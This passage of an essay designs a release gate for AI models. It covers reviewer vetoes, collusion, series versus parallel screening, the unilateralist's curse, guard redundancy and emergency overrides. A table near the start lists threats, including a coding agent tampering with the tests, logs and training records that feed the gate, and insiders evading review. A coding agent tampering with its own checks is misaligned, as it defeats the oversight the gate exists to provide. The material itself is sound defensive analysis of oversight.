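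| Erase the refusal | Developer | The refusal follows the training run | The developer trains a similar model from scratch |
| Change the gate | Coding agent | Tests, logs and training records count as part of the gate | Both signers misunderstand a change |
| Replace the reviewer | Chief executive | The refusal outlasts the reviewer, and a director must sign | The director sides with the chief executive |
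| Wait | Developer | Neither silence nor time approves anything | A reviewer who never answers blocks everything |

Testing one insider at a time leaves out conspiracies. Bunn and Sagan's *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* cites a database in which about 10 per cent of the crimes involved several insiders working together. A dishonest developer with one friendly reviewer would still need a second signature, but two corrupt reviewers drawn for the same request could approve anything. If two of the six were corrupt, one on each list, the draw would pair them on average once in nine requests. A developer could keep filing requests until the draw paired them, so the company should also limit how often anyone can file.

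### Approval in series and in parallel

The repairs also make it harder to release a safe model. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) studies how an organisation's structure affects its mistakes when the people judging projects sometimes reject good ones and accept bad ones. In a hierarchy, they judge a project in series, and it goes ahead only if all of them accept it. In what the paper calls a polyarchy, they judge in parallel, and one acceptance is enough.

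Suppose each screener independently accepts a good project with probability 0.9 and a bad one with probability 0.2. Two screeners in series accept a good project only if both accept it, which has probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Two in parallel reject it only if both are wrong, so they accept it with probability 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.99.

| Arrangement | Good projects accepted | Bad projects accepted |
|---|---|---|
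| One screener | 90% | 20% |
| Two in series | 81% | 4% |
| Two in parallel | 99% | 36% |
| Any two of three | 97% | 10% |

The first version of the gate had two screening steps in series, but a persistent developer could ask three reviewers at each step and needed only one to approve. That would let through 1 − 0.8³ = 49 per cent of dangerous models at each step, and 24 per cent overall. Drawing the reviewers at random lowers the overall figure to 4 per cent, but it also lowers the share of safe models that pass from 99.8 to 81 per cent.

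Suppose that 90 of every 100 requests are for safe models and 10 are for dangerous ones. On average, two reviewers in series would refuse 14.6 more of the safe models than a vote of any two out of three would, and stop 0.64 more of the dangerous ones. The stricter rule is therefore worth using only if a dangerous release does at least 23 times as much harm as a wrongful refusal.

For a new model that could help someone make a weapon, the harm could easily be that much greater, especially since a wrongful refusal often means only a few weeks' delay. For a small change to the model's tone, it probably isn't, and a two-out-of-three vote would do. In *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies* (1988), Sah and Stiglitz also included the cost of each evaluation when they worked out how large a committee should be and how many members must agree. A later note, *The robustness of optimal organizational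 architectures*, found that strict hierarchies and polyarchies are usually not the best arrangement.

### The unilateralist's curse

In 1859 Thomas Austin, a grazier, released a dozen or two European rabbits in Australia. Many other people could have done so but had not. The rabbits multiplied and ruined large areas of farmland. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses this case to illustrate that if any one of several people can take an action alone, whoever is most optimistic about it decides for all of them, even when they all mean well.

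In their model, each person's estimate of an action's value is the true value plus a random error. If the true value is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, each person has about a 16 per cent chance of thinking the action worthwhile. With N people, the chance that at least one of them goes ahead is

1 − 0.84ᴺ,

which is about 50 per cent for four people and 82 per cent for ten. The same would apply if ten companies had similar models and each had to decide whether to publish the weights.

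A veto reverses the problem, because the most pessimistic person decides. Bostrom and colleagues use the example of the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a resolution, and show that the mathematics is the same with the sign reversed. The two reviewers drawn for the gate have a 29 per cent chance of wrongly blocking a release with a true value of +1. If all six could veto every release, the chance would be 65 per cent. This is a good reason not to give a veto to everyone who might notice a problem, though everyone should be able to report problems to the two reviewers who have one.

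One solution in the paper is for someone who can act alone to ask how good the action would be if everyone else thought it a bad idea. Under the paper's assumptions, each of two such people should act only if they estimate the value at 0.54 or more, instead of anything above zero. With four people, the threshold rises to 1. By symmetry, each of two reviewers with a veto should use it only if their estimate is below −0.54.

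This would be poor advice for a safety reviewer who has seen a failed test. The advice rests on a theoretical model in which everyone has equally good evidence and a unit of harm matters as much as a unit of benefit. A reviewer with evidence that a colleague lacks should share it rather than discount it, and the harm from a dangerous AI model may be much larger than the benefit of a safe one. The advice fits better when both reviewers have read the same results and one only feels uneasy.

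Bostrom and colleagues also recommend majority voting, which came close to the best possible result in their model. But they concede that much of what people now consider progress came from individuals who defied their contemporaries. They mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access to them presumably disagreed. They respond that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that other pressures to conform may have been too strong in the past. A forum reply, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, also discusses the concession.

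The losses from vetoes are even harder to learn from history, because nobody sees what a blocked product would have done. The company could count the refusals that its reviewers later withdrew without any change to the model. This would give it a minimum figure for mistaken vetoes.

### Do more guards mean more security?

A company that worries about corrupt or careless reviewers might add a third signature. The political scientist Scott Sagan gave reasons for caution in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), written when many people wanted more guards at American nuclear sites after the attacks of 11 September 2001. He identified three ways in which adding guards can backfire:

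- An added guard may be an insider who helps the attackers.
- Guards may make less effort because they expect others to do the job.
- People may take more risks because they feel protected.

In 1984, officials assigned extra guards to the Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi after death threats. According to Bunn and Sagan, one of the new guards and a long-serving bodyguard arranged to be on duty together and killed her. In a database they cite in their guide, guards committed 41 per cent of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear sites. The figure shows that guards can be dangerous, but it leaves out the thefts they prevented, so it doesn't show that a site with fewer guards would lose less.

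In *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004), the psychologist Don Norman illustrates the second problem with NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed, apparently because someone had installed switches upside down. More than 100 people had taken part in its reviews. Norman suspects that they missed the fault partly because there were so many of them, though we can't tell this from the crash alone.

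In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Matthew Bunn (2004) replied to Sagan that more guards can also make each one more effective. A small force may not have enough people for a two-person rule. Against three attackers, one traitor among five guards is a serious problem, but one among twenty may hardly matter. Guards who expect to win are also less likely to run away.

Bunn then changed one of Sagan's assumptions about effort. Sagan had supposed that a lone guard is 75 per cent effective and that each extra guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. Bunn thought it more plausible that each extra guard multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85, or perhaps 0.95. The chance that at least one guard does the job is then:

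| Guards | Minus 15 points for each extra guard | Times 0.85 | Times 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

All three versions favour a second guard. They disagree about the third, and no public data showed which was right. Ghaffarzadegan later simulated Sagan's three problems in *How a System Backfires* (2008). Adding insiders made security worse, and reduced effort wasted resources, but feeling protected did not by itself make the system backfire. Because the simulation was built mostly on Sagan's hypotheses, it shows what would follow from them but does not test whether they are true. Sagan said in 2017 that the exchange had made both men realise how little good evidence there was about insider threats.

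For the release gate, this suggests spending money on making the two reviewers more independent before adding a third. If the company adds one, it should not rush the hiring. Bunn, adding to Sagan's reasons for caution, warned that pressure to recruit quickly can weaken background checks and let an attacker join the guards.

### Correcting a mistaken refusal

Norman adds a fourth problem to Sagan's three. If security gets in the way of work, the most dedicated employees will defeat it, for example by propping open a locked door with a waste basket. Staff who are sure a refusal is wrong will be tempted to bypass the gate unless they have a legitimate way to challenge the decision.

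Suppose the company discovers on a Friday evening that a trick lets customers read each other's conversations with the model. By ten o'clock a developer has retrained the model to resist the trick. The safety reviewer refuses to sign because the new version fails a test for dangerous advice, and the developer insists that the test is out of date. Four remedies are available:

| Remedy | How it would work | What it gives away | On Friday night |
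|---|---|---|---|
| Open override | The four reviewers not drawn for the request all sign, and the company's staff and the director hear of it at once | One careful person's refusal is no longer final | Takes hours, if all four are awake |
| Delay | The refusal holds for three days, after which the developer may release the model | Anyone patient can outlast a correct refusal | Leaves customers exposed until Monday |
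| Appeal | A director hears both sides and decides | One person, who may know less than the reviewer, has the last word | Depends on reaching and briefing the director |
| Expiry date | The refusal lapses after 30 days unless the reviewer renews it | A reviewer who falls ill or loses their job also loses the veto | No help |

The override is the most promising option for emergencies. NIST provides for an "audited override" in situations such as a threat to human life, and the organisation decides in advance who may use it and when. With the earlier probabilities, an override that all four remaining reviewers must sign would raise the share of safe models that get through from 81 to 93 per cent, while the share of dangerous ones would rise only from 4.0 to 4.2 per cent.

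But this assumes the four judge independently, and on Friday night they would all hear the same alarming story, perhaps from the same manager. If panic led all four to sign regardless in one case in ten, the gate would let through nearly 14 per cent of dangerous models. The reviewer who refused should therefore be able to explain the objection directly to the other four before any of them signs.

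A delay is a poor way to end a veto, but a short delay before an override takes effect could make the override safer. An hour between the fourth signature and the release would give the director time to step in. The wait should be much longer before publishing the model's weights, because nobody can undo that and it would seldom solve an emergency.

Expiry dates suit approvals better than refusals. If a refusal expires, the gate opens because someone failed to act, which brings back the danger of treating silence as consent. An expired approval only keeps the gate shut until someone looks again. For refusals, the company could instead set a date by which the reviewer must justify continuing the refusal. If the reviewer doesn't reply, the case would go to the director, and the refusal would stay in force in the meantime.

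An appeal is slower than an override but better for a dispute about the test itself, because the same dispute will come up again with the next model. The director could ask an outside expert whether the test is out of date. If the appeal succeeds, the request should go to two new reviewers instead of being approved, so that no one person has the power to release a model.

On Friday night, the company may not need to release anything. An engineer could switch off the feature that leaks conversations, or return to an earlier approved version if it lacks the flaw. Neither step puts an unapproved model into service, so one person could do either without waiting for a signature. The company would have to list these emergency steps in advance, because otherwise a dishonest engineer could describe almost any change as a restriction. Customers would lose the feature for the weekend, and an engineer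 with a grudge could switch it off without good cause, but people would notice quickly and the company could turn it back on.
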